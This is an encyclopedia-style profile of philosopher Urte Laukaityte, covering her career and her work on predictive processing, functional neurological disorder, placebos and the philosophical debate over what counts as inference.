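# Urte Laukaityte: philosopher of cognitive science and early PIBBSS fellow

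## Education, career and the theory of the predictive brain

Urte Laukaityte, born in Vilnius in 1992, is a philosopher of cognitive science and a writer. Most of her academic work is in theoretical psychiatry, which studies what mental disorders are and what could cause them. She earned a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and then took a postdoctoral position at Aarhus University in Denmark. Outside academia, she writes about the history of medicine and works on a podcast about human, animal and machine minds. She was an early fellow of PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a programme that brings scholars of natural intelligence into research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend.

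### Degrees and academic posts

Laukaityte took a BA in linguistics at Cambridge and an MSc in cognitive science at Edinburgh before moving to philosophy. She was a PhD candidate in philosophy at Berkeley at the time of Akademie Solitude's profile *Urte Laukaityte*, which lists the earlier degrees without years.

Her doctorate was on "an inferential account of symptom perception" and its implications for psychiatry, according to Aarhus University's notice *Urte Laukaityte*. Roughly, such an account holds that a symptom such as pain or weakness is a conclusion the brain reaches about the body, and that this conclusion may not match the body's actual state. Neither the Aarhus notice nor the Public Domain Review's profile, also titled *Urte Laukaityte*, gives the dissertation's title, date or committee, though both treat the degree as complete.

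Laukaityte probably finished her doctorate between December 2024 and June 2025. She was still working on her dissertation when she lectured at Tartu in Estonia on 2 December, according to the University of Tartu's *Urte Laukaityte guest lecture on the philosophy of psychiatry*. The notice omits the year, but it was almost certainly 2024, because the notice appeared beside an invitation to an open day in January 2025. The Centre for Ethics, in its *Topic* listing, also announced another visitor from the same residency, in the same lecture room, for Monday 25 November, and that date fell on a Monday in 2024. By June 2025 Laukaityte was speaking at a conference in Helsinki under an Aarhus address. The estimate assumes that Aarhus hired her after she had completed the degree, as universities usually do with postdocs.

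At Aarhus she joined the Department of Philosophy and History of Ideas, on the research project "Rationality, Destigmatisation, and Mental Disorder" under the philosopher Somogy Varga. The university's notice is undated and does not include the length of the post.

### Fellowships and residencies

During her years at Berkeley, Laukaityte held several varied outside fellowships. In 2022 she was a Global Priorities Fellow of the Oxford-based Forethought Foundation. Global priorities research studies where limited money and effort would do the most good. *Global Priorities Fellowship*, the foundation's advertisement for the 2019 round, describes the fellowship as part-time, remote work meant to help graduate students in philosophy and economics contribute to this research.

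Laukaityte was an unusual choice for the fellowship. Most of the 37 people listed in the Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows* were economists or moral and political philosophers, with interests such as long-run growth, population ethics and the ethics of the far future. She was the only one to list psychiatry. Her other stated interests were global mental health, personalised medicine and "gentle medicine", in which she included possible placebo treatments. She did not mention AI, though several other fellows did.

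She was also a fellow at the Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute, which is closer to her own subject. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, in *Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute with Dr. Andrew Serazin, Dr. Erica Cartmill*, describes a three-week programme in which mostly early-career researchers from different disciplines explore questions about cognition and intelligence together. The foundation funded her fellowship, which Akademie Solitude mentions without giving the year.

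Akademie Schloss Solitude is a residency centre in Stuttgart, Germany, best known for hosting artists. Laukaityte stayed there from October 2022 to June 2023, in its scientific category. Her later residency, at Susimetsa Philosophicum in Pärnu County, Estonia, was a writing retreat in a villa that the German philosopher and bioethicist Theda Rehbock left to the organisation. According to its *Call for Proposals for Theda Rehbock’s Philosophy Residency 2024/2025* (2024), residents work on a paper, a grant proposal or a book, and choose their own dates and length of stay. The length of Laukaityte's stay is therefore unclear, but she was in residence when she gave the Tartu lecture.

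### The podcast and the magazines

Laukaityte's connection with the summer institute continued after her fellowship. She is part of the small team behind *Many Minds*, the Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute's podcast on the varieties of mind. The podcast's credits list Kensy Cooperrider as host and producer and Laukaityte as assistant producer. Aeon's profile *Urte Laukaityte* gives her the same title, though on her Bluesky page Laukaityte (2025) shortens it to "producer". Of the 21 episodes the show released in 2024, 19 were interviews and two were essays, including one by Laukaityte about placebos.

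She is also a contributing editor of the *Public Domain Review*, an online magazine about works that are out of copyright. In November 2025 she published a guide there to the drawings of Aubrey Beardsley, the English illustrator of the 1890s. Her essays in that magazine, *History Today* and *Aeon* are often about episodes in the history of medicine.

### Philosophy in the service of science

Laukaityte's career spans many fields, and she calls this kind of work "synthetic philosophy". In her Helsinki talk, she argued for recognising it as an approach of its own, alongside the analytic and continental traditions into which people usually divide the discipline. The abstract is in the University of Helsinki's *Book of Abstracts Method and Convergence 2025* (2025).

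Her criticism of analytic philosophy, which prizes clarity and close argument, comes from the philosopher Neil Levy, who holds that it works like a scientific paradigm in Thomas Kuhn's sense, a shared framework that settles in advance which puzzles are worth solving. Practitioners get good at those puzzles and drift away from questions that matter to anyone else. Continental philosophers are more daring and take on bigger themes, but in her view they have little interest in supporting scientific research. Synthetic philosophy would keep the clarity and the closeness to science and add some of the continental range. Her model is William James, the American philosopher who helped to advance the sciences of the mind. She thinks such work is most useful where a science is not yet developed enough to get much further just by following its present course.

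Laukaityte acknowledges that much of this work already exists in analytic departments, where other writers call it naturalistic philosophy, synthetic philosophy or philosophy in science. Her proposal is therefore largely about a name, and a sceptic could reply that people already doing the work can continue without one. Laukaityte weighed the advantages and disadvantages of a separate label and decided in favour of it, though the abstract does not list them.

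The description fits her own practice. Psychiatry is a young science with many findings and no agreed theory to unify them, and she most often applies the framework of predictive processing to it.

### How predictive processing works

According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, compares the predictions with what arrives, and uses the errors to correct itself. Much of the processing therefore runs in the opposite direction from the intuitive picture of perception, in which the senses send signals to the brain and the brain assembles them into an experience.

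Someone waiting for an important call, with a phone on silent in their pocket, may feel it buzz and then find that nobody has called. This happens to many people, and the buzz feels real.

The expectation of a call is a *prior*, which is what a system expects before new evidence arrives. Priors need not be conscious. If someone has carried a phone in the same pocket for years, their brain may come to treat a flutter at the thigh as a call, whether or not they are thinking about the phone. The expectation of a call leads to a more specific prediction of rhythmic pressure at a certain spot on the skin. The actual input is cloth brushing against the skin. The difference between the predicted and actual input is the *prediction error*. The brain can revise the prediction (it was only cloth) or dismiss the error as noise and keep the prediction.

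Which of these happens depends on *precision*, the estimated reliability of a prior or a signal, which sets how much weight it gets. Touch through fabric on a moving leg is unreliable, so the error gets little weight, while the prior gets a lot because the call is due. As a result, the person actually feels a buzz rather than merely suspecting one. On this theory, what a person perceives is the brain's best current guess, and there is no raw sensation to check it against. If the same person stood still with a hand on the phone, the signal would be more reliable, the error would get more weight, and the false buzz would probably not occur.

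The brain has to estimate precision, and the estimate can be wrong. If it gives priors too much weight, a person perceives what they expect, largely regardless of the evidence, while too much weight on prediction errors means the brain treats random fluctuations as meaningful.

This happens at many levels at once. Lower levels deal with things like pressure on a patch of skin, and higher ones with things like phones and callers. Each level sends predictions to the one below and receives errors back. Only errors that a lower level cannot account for travel further up, where they may eventually change a belief.

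*Active inference* extends the theory from perception to action, which also reduces the mismatch between prediction and input. Someone who feels a flutter through cloth can take out the phone and settle the matter, because a blank screen is much better evidence. More strangely, the theory holds that the brain starts the reaching movement by predicting how the arm would feel if the hand were already in the pocket. Since the hand is not there yet, this creates a prediction error, which the body removes by moving until the prediction comes true. For this to work, the brain has to briefly lower the precision of the signals from the resting arm. Otherwise those signals would correct the prediction, and the arm would stay where it was.

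Descriptions of the predictive brain often use words like "predicts" and "guesses", but whether a brain literally infers anything is disputed, and Laukaityte has written about the question.

### Why it appealed to people who study mental illness

Psychiatrists mostly diagnose by symptoms, because for most disorders nobody knows the mechanism. Predictive processing suggests possible mechanisms. It describes perception, belief, action and the sense of one's own body in the same few terms, so a theorist can ask which parameter has gone wrong in very different symptoms. Hearing a voice when nobody is speaking looks like a larger version of the phantom buzz, in which a prior overrides the evidence from the ears. A delusion might instead begin when the brain gives too much weight to small errors, so that ordinary coincidences seem meaningful and the person adopts a belief that would explain them.

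Ideas of this kind helped to build computational psychiatry, a field that models mental disorders as differences in how the brain processes information. Researchers can test these models by giving people a perceptual task and estimating from their answers how heavily each person relies on expectation. The models can also describe how an illness might develop, with one wrong estimate distorting what the person learns next. The field draws in people from several disciplines. *From Computation to the First-Person*, by Humpston, Adams and colleagues, for instance, has thirteen co-authors, including psychiatrists, neuroscientists and a philosopher. It examines hearing voices, and the conviction that something is interfering with one's thoughts, in schizophrenia-type psychoses.

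The framework's flexibility is also the main reason to be wary of it. Because priors and precisions can both vary freely, a theorist can explain almost any symptom after the fact. Researchers have attributed psychosis both to priors that are too weak and to priors that are too strong. Both explanations could be right, for different symptoms or different levels of processing, but researchers have to show that by measurement. Theorists also risk seeing malfunction where there is none. Someone with depression who slows down may be acting on a false prediction that effort will not be worthwhile. Or their body may really be in a state where effort is more taxing than usual, in which case the prediction is accurate and slowing down is sensible.

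In the pocket example, the skin, the nerves and the phone all work, and the person still feels something that did not happen. A theory that allows for this lets researchers take a symptom seriously as an experience without first finding damage to explain it, which is probably its most useful feature for Laukaityte's purposes. Nearly all the conditions that Akademie Solitude lists as her subject call for this approach: psychogenic illness, placebo and nocebo effects (improvement or worsening that comes from expectation and context), hypnosis, mass hysteria, and disorders that appear only in certain cultures or periods. In *Psychosomatic Mental Illness*, an undated summary of her Berkeley project, Laukaityte goes further and suggests that the mechanism behind such bodily symptoms could also produce psychiatric ones.

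## Bodily symptoms, placebos and suggestion

People with functional neurological disorder (FND) have real neurological symptoms, such as seizures, paralysis, tremor or numbness, without the disease or damage that would normally explain them. According to *Cognitive rehabilitation for functional neurological disorder*, at least 80 to 140 people in every 100,000 have FND at any one time, more than have multiple sclerosis, motor neurone disease and brain tumours combined.

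### Telling FND from feigning and from missed disease

Doctors used to diagnose FND by ruling out other conditions. Since 2013 the main American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, DSM-5, has called for positive signs instead. Many of these signs, including the two that *The Medicolegal Implications of Functional Neurological Disorder* gives for weakness and tremor, depend on a contrast between deliberate and automatic movement. To look for Hoover's sign, a doctor asks a patient with a weak leg to press that heel into the bed, and the patient cannot. The doctor then asks the patient to lift the other leg against resistance. People automatically push down with the opposite heel when they do this, and the "weak" leg now pushes with normal strength. In the test for functional tremor, the patient taps a rhythm with the steady hand, and the shaking hand either takes on the same rhythm or stops shaking.

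These signs are good evidence that the nerves and muscles still work, but much weaker evidence that the patient is honest, because someone faking a weak leg might well show Hoover's sign too. *Biopsychosocial interplay of personal injury insurance, legal frameworks, and functional neurological disorder* acknowledges that the tests may not separate FND from deliberate deception. A malingerer fakes symptoms for money or another outside gain, and a person with factitious disorder fakes them to get care, whereas people with FND experience their symptoms as involuntary. Intentional faking accounts for only a small minority of cases, according to *A practical guide to assessing functional motor weakness*, though any such count would miss successful fakers.

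Positive signs are more useful against the other worry, that doctors have missed a disease, because a leg with a damaged nerve does not regain its strength when the patient's attention moves elsewhere. Misdiagnosis is rare among skilled clinicians, according to the Australian recommendations in *Managing functional neurological disorder*, but FND often coexists with other diseases, and structural disease often triggers it. An FND diagnosis can then hide a second illness, as in *Diagnostic Overshadowing in Functional Neurological Disorder*, a 2026 case report on a patient whose FND drew attention away from a serious nerve disease.

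### The argument of the Tartu lecture

In her lecture at Tartu, Laukaityte asked how a mind could produce such symptoms. The short abstract published by the University of Tartu contains her whole argument.

She starts by rejecting an assumption doctors rely on every day, that a symptom reliably indicates an underlying disease. On her view, a symptom results from "inferential decision-making" in the cognitive system. This process is open to bias, so the symptom may not match the state of the body. How well it matches depends on personality (a tendency to negative emotion, for instance), personal history such as trauma, cultural beliefs about illness, current stress and the kind of symptom. Fluctuating, chronic symptoms in several parts of the body are the most likely to diverge from disease. In most cases symptoms and disease still correspond closely. FND, in which people have often extreme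 symptoms but no physiological disease, lies at the far end of the same range, so explaining it requires no special mechanism.

Laukaityte calls this the most plausible cognitive model available and credits it to the Belgian health psychologist Omer Van den Bergh and his colleagues. *Symptoms and the body* (2017), by Van den Bergh, Witthöft and colleagues, shows that much of the evidence for a continuous range comes from people with undisputed diseases. In studies of thousands of patients with chronic obstructive lung disease, breathlessness correlated only weakly with measured airflow (0.28 in one study, 0.36 in another). When heart patients reported an irregular heartbeat, monitors recorded one at the same moment in 17% to 61% of cases, depending on the study. In a study of people with diabetes, 43% underestimated their blood sugar and 17% overestimated it.

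Figures like these make it hard to separate "explained" from "unexplained" symptoms, but they are weaker evidence that one mechanism operates across the whole range. Some of the mismatch may come from crude measurement, since airflow is only one of the factors that affect breathlessness.

The model also explains why the factors on Laukaityte's list matter. A toothache is intense and easy to locate, so expectation has little influence on how it feels, while fatigue is vague and expectation can influence it more. Context also matters, including how a question is worded. In studies of anxious, symptom-prone people who breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, an unpleasant emotional setting weakened the link between their breathing and their ratings. This happened when researchers asked about a "symptom" such as breathlessness, but not when they asked about a neutral "sensation" such as the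 intensity of breathing.

Laukaityte extends the model to FND. Van den Bergh and colleagues wrote mainly about complaints such as pain, fatigue and breathlessness, and an earlier predictive account by Edwards and others had dealt with functional paralysis and movement disorders. The extension needs some defence, because a paralysed leg fails to move as well as feeling wrong. If movements begin as predictions, as active inference holds, a confident prediction that the leg will stay still could keep it still. This would also help explain Hoover's sign, since the prediction would weaken when the patient concentrates on the other leg.

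### How an expectation can outweigh the body

In its simplest form the model is a weighted average of what the brain expects and what the body signals, with precision as the weight:

felt intensity = (precision of prior × expected intensity + precision of signal × signalled intensity) ÷ (precision of prior + precision of signal)

Suppose someone expects pain of 6 out of 10 with a precision of 4, and the signal from the body is 2 with a precision of 1. These numbers are invented for illustration and are not Laukaityte's. The felt pain is (4×6 + 1×2)/5 = 5.2, much nearer to the expectation than to the signal. If the precisions are swapped, the same signal gets more weight than the same expectation, and the felt pain is (1×6 + 4×2)/5 = 2.8. With the original precisions and a signal of zero, the person still feels pain of 4.8.

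To the patient, that pain feels like any other. Van den Bergh and colleagues use the phrase "sensing is believing" to describe how the patient has a strong, immediate feeling that the symptom can be trusted, because the weighing happens outside awareness.

Priors this strong can come from learning. Van den Bergh and colleagues describe experiments in which volunteers repeatedly breathed carbon dioxide, which causes real breathlessness, together with a harmless smell. Later the smell alone could bring on symptoms. This happened only with unpleasant smells, and only in people who were prone to negative emotion or already had unexplained symptoms. An association apparently has to seem plausible before people learn it.

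### Symptoms from pictures

The model's boldest claim is that symptoms need no trigger in the body. Bogaerts, Van Den Houte and colleagues tested this in *Brain mediators of negative affect-induced physical symptom reporting* (2023) by showing unpleasant, neutral and pleasant pictures to 60 women in a brain scanner. Half were healthy, and half had fibromyalgia (chronic widespread pain), irritable bowel syndrome or both. Nothing painful was done to them. After each block of pictures, the women rated their negative emotions and physical symptoms such as headache, nausea and dizziness.

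Both groups reported more symptoms after unpleasant pictures than after neutral ones, but the increase was larger in patients (about 21%) than in controls (about 5%) (p = 0.025; percentages converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates). The pictures upset both groups to a similar degree, so stronger emotion does not explain the difference. When the researchers compared unpleasant with pleasant pictures, the difference between the groups was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.15).

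The brain scans are easier to overinterpret. Bogaerts and colleagues measured a pattern of brain activity that predicts how much pain people report when something hurts them. The pattern's response to unpleasant pictures was higher in patients than in controls (p = 0.026), and they conclude that patients' brains process negative emotion as if it were a painful stimulus. But the difference arose because the pattern weakened in the controls while hardly changing in the patients, so the patients may lack some damping that healthy people have. The pattern also accounted for only about a fifth of the difference in symptoms, and about three quarters of the patients were taking medication, while none of the controls were. Because these patients had pain and bowel syndromes, the experiment supports Laukaityte's claim about FND only by analogy.

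### Does the model predict anything?

A sceptic can object that this account redescribes symptoms in the language of statistics. The objection is serious because the same felt pain of 5.2 follows from an expectation of 6 with precisions of 4 and 1, and from an expectation of 10 with precisions of 2 and 3. Crippen (2026), in *Errors or Adaptations*, makes a related complaint about predictive processing in psychiatry generally. If disorders can arise from accurate as well as inaccurate predictions, and those predictions can be either causes or consequences of the disorder, it is hard to say what finding would count against the theory.

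Van den Bergh and colleagues answer that researchers can measure the parts separately. They propose giving a person the same stimulus many times and recording how much the ratings vary, since low variation is a sign of high precision. Their model also competes with an older one, in which anxious people monitor their bodies too closely and amplify real sensations. People with unexplained symptoms tend to be worse at judging changes in their breathing, and they more often report touches that never happened. Both findings fit the inferential model better than the older one, which might lead us to expect such people to detect bodily changes unusually well. But both were already known when Van den Bergh and colleagues proposed their model, so they support it less than successful predictions of new results would.

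A newer test gave the model little support. *Physical Activity Decreases Somatic Symptom Distress in the Affect and Symptom Paradigm*, a preregistered study of 144 people, used the same method of provoking symptoms with pictures. The researchers told some participants to attend to their bodies and distracted the others, but symptoms did not differ significantly between the two groups. In the model, attention adjusts the weights, so symptoms should probably have differed.

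The reply therefore works in the laboratory, where experimenters can set the expectation and the signal in advance. But a doctor who attributes one patient's paralysis to a strong prior, without an independent measure of that prior, has so far only redescribed the paralysis.

### Are the priors errors?

Laukaityte speaks of "bias and mismatch", and *Persistent physical symptoms as perceptual dysregulation* (2018), a review that Van den Bergh co-wrote, calls lasting symptoms "failures of inference". Crippen doubts that a mismatch is always a failure. Someone who has survived violence may expect danger and avoid it by taking precautions, so the prediction keeps turning out false because the person acted on it. In a war, it is sensible to treat every bang as an attack even if most are not. Crippen also asks whose standard defines a normal prior. Among the Ariaal nomads of Kenya, people with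 traits linked to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder do better at securing food, and it would be odd to say that they fall ill when they move to a city and recover when they go home.

Van den Bergh and colleagues accept much of this. They describe a "better safe than sorry" strategy, in which a false alarm does less harm than a missed threat. Anxious people, for example, class mild resistance to breathing as strong. They even suggest that deciding one is ill may be less distressing than not knowing. But deciding quickly later brings more worry, which brings more symptoms. Crippen accepts that many of these patients need treatment, and compares the damage done by constant vigilance to a muscle torn while escaping a rabid dog.

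The adaptive reading fits breathlessness and pain better than it fits FND. Years of paralysis do far more harm than a false alarm, and it is hard to see what danger they avert. A way of weighing evidence can serve most people well and still go badly wrong in some. Calling the result an error need not mean blaming the patient. Van den Bergh and colleagues regard the result as the patient's best guess, and hope that this view will reduce the stigma.

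### Placebo, nocebo and hypnosis

If an expectation can create pain, it should also be able to relieve it. Suppose the body signals pain of 6 and a dummy pill leads the brain to expect 2. If the signal and the expectation have equal precision, the person feels 4. If a treatment inspires more confidence, so that the expectation has three times the precision of the signal, the person feels 3. Real placebos show a similar pattern. Clark (2024) notes in *Hacking the Predictive Mind* that inert injections usually relieve more pain than inert pills.

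Placebos can affect the body as well as what patients report. Drugs that block the body's opioid receptors can block placebo pain relief, so the relief must depend partly on the body's own painkillers. In a study of Parkinson's disease, patients who had received four injections of the drug apomorphine later responded to salt water as strongly as to the drug, with matching changes in brain activity. Patients with no experience of the drug showed no such response.

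Nocebo effects are the harmful counterpart of placebo effects. Some people who take statins, which lower cholesterol, expect muscle pain and then blame the drug for ordinary aches, or develop new ones. Clark describes work in which patients became more willing to resume the drug after learning that they lacked a gene variant linked to this pain. In hypnosis, words alone can create the expectation. Van den Bergh and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which hypnotic suggestions of pain activated many of the same areas as painful heat.

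In *Rehabilitating placebo*, an audio essay for *Many Minds*, Laukaityte (2024) covers the mechanisms, ethics and history of placebos. She argues that doctors should deliberately make better use of them, including as "a treatment in its own right", a phrase quoted in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Rehabilitating placebo with Urte Laukaityte*. She wants placebos to be seen as more than a nuisance in drug trials, and Burke, Sandra and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing placebo effects and mitigating nocebo effects*, describe a similar change of view in psychiatry and medicine.

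One of the first trials she discusses is FIDELITY, a Finnish study of keyhole surgery for worn, torn knee cartilage. Surgeons randomly gave 146 patients either the real operation or a sham one. A year later, scores on a 100-point knee scale had improved by an average of 21.7 points after the real operation and 23.3 after the sham.

The trial is strong evidence against the operation but weaker evidence that placebos work, because it had no untreated group and some knees get better by themselves. Clark distinguishes the "placebo response", which is any improvement after a dummy treatment, from the "placebo effect", which is the part caused by expectation and similar mechanisms.

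Laukaityte also discusses trials of open-label placebos, which are more useful to her case. Patients in these trials know the pills are inert, so the usual ethical objection that placebos require deception doesn't apply. In a trial of 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome, 59% of those taking open placebos improved substantially, against 35% of the control group. In another, of 83 people with chronic back pain, usual pain fell by 30% with open placebos and by 9% with usual treatment alone. But patients knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, so hope or politeness could account for some of the difference.

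It is puzzling that an honest placebo can work even when the patient knows what it is. Clark argues that the relevant predictions are mostly hidden and come from a lifetime of taking pills and seeing doctors, so a sentence of explanation does not erase them. That may be right, but then researchers cannot discover a patient's prior simply by asking.

Placebos ease pain and stiffness in Parkinson's disease but do not stop brain cells from dying, and they have no effect on the bacteria that cause pneumonia. Laukaityte's case is therefore stronger for symptoms than for illnesses whose danger comes from a disease process that expectation cannot change.

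### Blindfolds and magnetised trees

To separate the effects of a treatment from the effects of expecting it, researchers must keep patients from knowing whether they are receiving it. Laukaityte (2018), in *Mesmerising Science*, traces this method to Paris in 1784. The German physician Franz Mesmer was treating fashionable patients there with what he called animal magnetism. He believed that an invisible fluid ran through the body, that blockages in it caused disease, and that he could clear them with movements of his hands. Patients shook, sobbed and fainted, and many felt better afterwards. The king appointed a commission to investigate, led by Benjamin Franklin, then the American ambassador.

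The commissioners saw that either the fluid or the patients' imagination could be responsible, so they tested each without the other. Mesmer refused to take part, so they worked with his follower Charles Deslon. Deslon magnetised an apricot tree in Franklin's orchard, and a twelve-year-old boy he had chosen then hugged several other trees, none of them magnetised, and collapsed at the fourth. A blindfolded woman had a convulsive crisis within three minutes because she believed Deslon was magnetising her, though he was not there. Another woman chatted happily for half an hour while a magnetiser worked on her from behind a paper screen. When he came out and made the same movements in front of her, she convulsed within minutes.

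The tests involved a handful of people, but the results were consistent. Imagination produced the crises even without magnetism, which had no effect on its own. The commissioners also refused to judge the treatment by whether patients recovered over time, because they knew many illnesses pass on their own. Their account appeared in English in 1785 as *Report of Dr. Benjamin Franklin, and other commissioners*.

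Deslon largely accepted the finding about the fluid but replied that the treatment was still useful, even if it worked through imagination. Laukaityte makes a similar case for placebos, but she has better trials to draw on, and patients can be told they are receiving a placebo. She also thinks it was reasonable for Mesmer to propose another invisible force in an age of discoveries about electricity, gravity and new gases, and she sees the beginnings of hypnosis in his sessions.

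### A nose operation in Vienna

Laukaityte returned to discredited medicine in a 2025 essay for *Aeon* on the nasogenital theory, which linked the nose to the sexual organs. According to the summary in Ground News' *One Woman's Nose and Two Men's Hubris*, the essay opens in Vienna in February 1895. Emma Eckstein, who is 30, has stomach pains and some sadness, especially around her periods. Wilhelm Fliess, a young doctor from Berlin, is about to operate on her. Sigmund Freud, a physician and trusted family friend, has recommended him.

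The theory seemed less strange in 1895 than it does now. Like the genitals, the lining of the nose contains tissue that swells with blood, and doctors of the time attributed many complaints to reflexes between distant organs. Fliess also seemed to have experimental support, because dabbing cocaine on certain spots inside the nose appeared to relieve period pain. But the relief could have come from cocaine passing into the blood, or from the patients' expectations. He could have checked by putting cocaine on other spots, or water on the same ones, without telling patients which. The French commissioners had run a similar test with trees a century earlier.

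Freud's letters to Fliess record that Eckstein then bled heavily for weeks and nearly died, and that another surgeon found a long strip of gauze Fliess had left in the wound. A year later Freud decided that her bleeding had been hysterical.

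## What counts as an inference

Laukaityte's account of symptoms depends on brains being able to draw conclusions, which many philosophers deny. A patient with functional paralysis has not reasoned their way into being unable to move a leg. If only people can reason, the patient's brain has not done so either, and calling the process "inference" is at best a figure of speech.

Scientists use the word "inference" much more freely. Psychologists describe perceiving as inferring, neuroscientists say that the brain solves inference problems, and biologists say that single cells infer the structure of their surroundings. Matteo Colombo, a philosopher at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, and Laukaityte largely side with the scientists in *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025), a chapter in the Routledge volume *Neurocognitive Foundations of Mind*. They summarised the chapter on the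 Brains blog in October 2025.

### A broader definition

Laukaityte and Colombo's blog post *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* describes the traditional view, on which people infer by reflecting on statements they regard as premises and drawing a conclusion from them. The inference is good if the premises warrant the conclusion, by something like a rule of logic. On this view, only a creature with language and consciousness can infer.

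In the chapter, they find three faults with existing accounts. Many make inference too intellectual. Many treat it as the complete opposite of association, in which one thought merely triggers another. Many also imply that a mind that infers is in touch only with its own conclusions and not with the world.

Laukaityte and Colombo define inference instead as a "rationally evaluable transition" from input and current representations to an output representation, in the context of information that matters to the organism. A representation is an internal state that stands for something. Suppose a walker in snake country sees a dark, curved shape in the grass and jumps back before thinking. The shape provides the input, the walker's standing expectation of snakes is a current representation, and the output represents a snake. The walker did not deliberate, but we can still judge the transition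 as reasonable because snakes are common there. The same transition would be harder to defend in an office.

Laukaityte and Colombo judge such steps by ecological rationality, which rates a way of deciding by how well it suits the environment in which an organism uses it. Speed and economy count as well as truth, so a walker who jumps at sticks to be safe can still be quite rational. Critics can object that this conflates reasoning about what is true with reasoning about what to do. Laukaityte and Colombo accept that description and consider it an advantage, because outside formal logic creatures infer in order to get something done.

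The broad use of the word dates back at least to the 1800s, when the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz described perceptions as "unconscious conclusions", though he knew he was extending a word for conscious thought. Laukaityte and Colombo want a philosophical account that fits scientific practice closely enough to be useful to scientists. They don't ask logicians to change their usage.

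### The argument from "taking"

Paul Boghossian, a philosopher at New York University, has argued in detail for a narrower view. His *What is inference?* (2012) gives the example of someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained in the night, concludes that the streets are wet and chooses their shoes accordingly. His *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018) contrasts this reasoning with the habit of a gloomy person who always follows the thought "I am having so much fun" with thoughts of all the suffering in the world. The first thought leads to the second because of what it is about, but the fun is not the person's reason for believing in the suffering.

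Boghossian's explanation is that the gloomy person does not *take* the first thought to support the second. He calls this requirement the taking condition, and it supports a short argument against the broad definition:

1. To infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that.
2. Brains and cells take nothing to support anything.
3. So brains and cells do not infer.

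Even for people, the first premise is open to doubt. Someone checking a proof consciously judges that one line supports the next, but the person choosing shoes probably doesn't. Boghossian answers that the taking is tacit, much as the rules for unlocking a phone still guide someone who no longer thinks about them. He says the same of a child playing hide-and-seek who sees a friend's bicycle against a tree and decides that the friend must be hiding behind a different tree. He guesses that children grasp the idea of one thing following from another at around three or four, but says he doesn't know the research.

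There is also a threat of infinite regress, because if people had to infer that their premises support a conclusion, that inference would need a taking of its own, and so on. Boghossian replies that in basic cases people see by intuition that the conclusion follows. The taking can then guide thought directly, as a tennis player's plan to hit a backhand when the ball comes to the left guides the stroke without further reasoning. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, accepts that the idea may be coherent but argues that it cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference, and that philosophers can understand inference without it.

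If takings can be tacit, it is harder to argue that the visual system lacks them. A grey disc that is lighter at the top usually looks like a bump, because the visual system works as if light came from above. Something like a rule guides the step from shading to shape. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) hold in *Inferential Transitions* that rules built into a cognitive system's architecture are enough for implicit taking. If they are right, the second premise is false of some unconscious processes. But their account covers only representations with a language-like structure. Vision may not use any, and Laukaityte and Colombo don't think inference requires them.

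Boghossian excludes vision mainly because people are responsible for how they reason. Nobody blames a person for digesting badly, and nobody can decide to see the disc as a dent. Susanna Siegel, the philosopher whose work inspired the broad definition, thinks perception is still open to rational criticism. If someone sees anger in a friend's neutral face because they wrongly believe the friend is angry, Siegel would say the experience itself is partly unreasonable. Others oppose the whole idea of inference by parts of a person. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Inference and Consciousness* describes one such argument, by Kirk Ludwig and Wade Munroe.

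The second premise is safest for a single cell. A bacterium swimming towards food keeps going for longer if the concentration has risen over the last few seconds, but it surely has no view about what supports what. Boghossian doubts that even the piping plover can infer. This bird pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, and it stops pretending for a particular animal once it learns that the animal is harmless. He thinks inferring requires the ability to have done otherwise, and he finds it hard to see that ability in a bird.

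Laukaityte and Colombo can grant all this about the bacterium, because they reject the first premise. Digestion is harder for them, because it can also be fast, economical and well suited to its surroundings. If the bacterium's change of course is an inference, that must be because some state inside the cell represents the food. A sceptic can reply that this state is just a chemical whose level depends on the food. One reader complained similarly under the blog post that the definition only moves the problem from consciousness to representation.

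Laukaityte and Colombo mention that computer scientists say artificial systems sometimes draw better inferences than humans. They say that "potentially certain artificial systems" could meet their own definition, but they name none in the post. The definition refers to information relevant to an organism, so they would presumably have to explain what takes the organism's place in a machine. Boghossian excludes machines because people don't hold them responsible for their reasoning, though they might hold the designers, builders or users responsible.

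### How much of this is about a word

Boghossian and his opponents disagree less than their argument suggests. He says he chose to study the kind of inference people are answerable for, and he allows that a thinner notion may well explain what scientists call inference in animals, vision and machines. That thinner notion is enough for Laukaityte's work on symptoms. For example, if a brain turns a strong expectation into paralysis, a doctor can ask whether that step was a good one without asking what the patient was thinking.

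It remains an open question whether conscious reasoning differs from the rest only in degree. Laukaityte and Colombo think there is a continuum from merely causal transitions to conscious inference in words. Where a case falls depends on, among other things, the kind of system, the representations it draws on and how it uses the result. Boghossian thinks there is a break between children and other animals. That is a strange place to put it, because he also says he is reluctant to rest much on claims about the minds of either.

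Paul Bello, commenting on Laukaityte and Colombo's post, makes a better case for a break between deliberate reasoning and unconscious processing. Deliberate reasoning seems more flexible, and it may deal with more abstract information. It also involves a person doing something with the premises, whereas the results of unconscious processes just come to mind. Bello suspects that such powers differ sharply between species. A continuum could still contain sharp changes, but then the interesting work would be explaining them, and calling everything along it "inference" would not help much.

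### Delusion as incorrect inference

In psychiatry, the meaning of "inference" affects a diagnosis. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the last two editions of the main American diagnostic manual define a delusion as a false belief "based on incorrect inference about external reality" that the person firmly keeps despite what almost everyone else believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) includes cases such as patients who believe that someone of higher status is in love with them, or that they are dead.

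Laukaityte and Colombo examine this definition in *Delusion and Inference* (2024), a chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of the Philosophy of Delusion*. They argue that researchers in different fields mean different things by "inference", and that this has led to confusion and merely verbal disputes.

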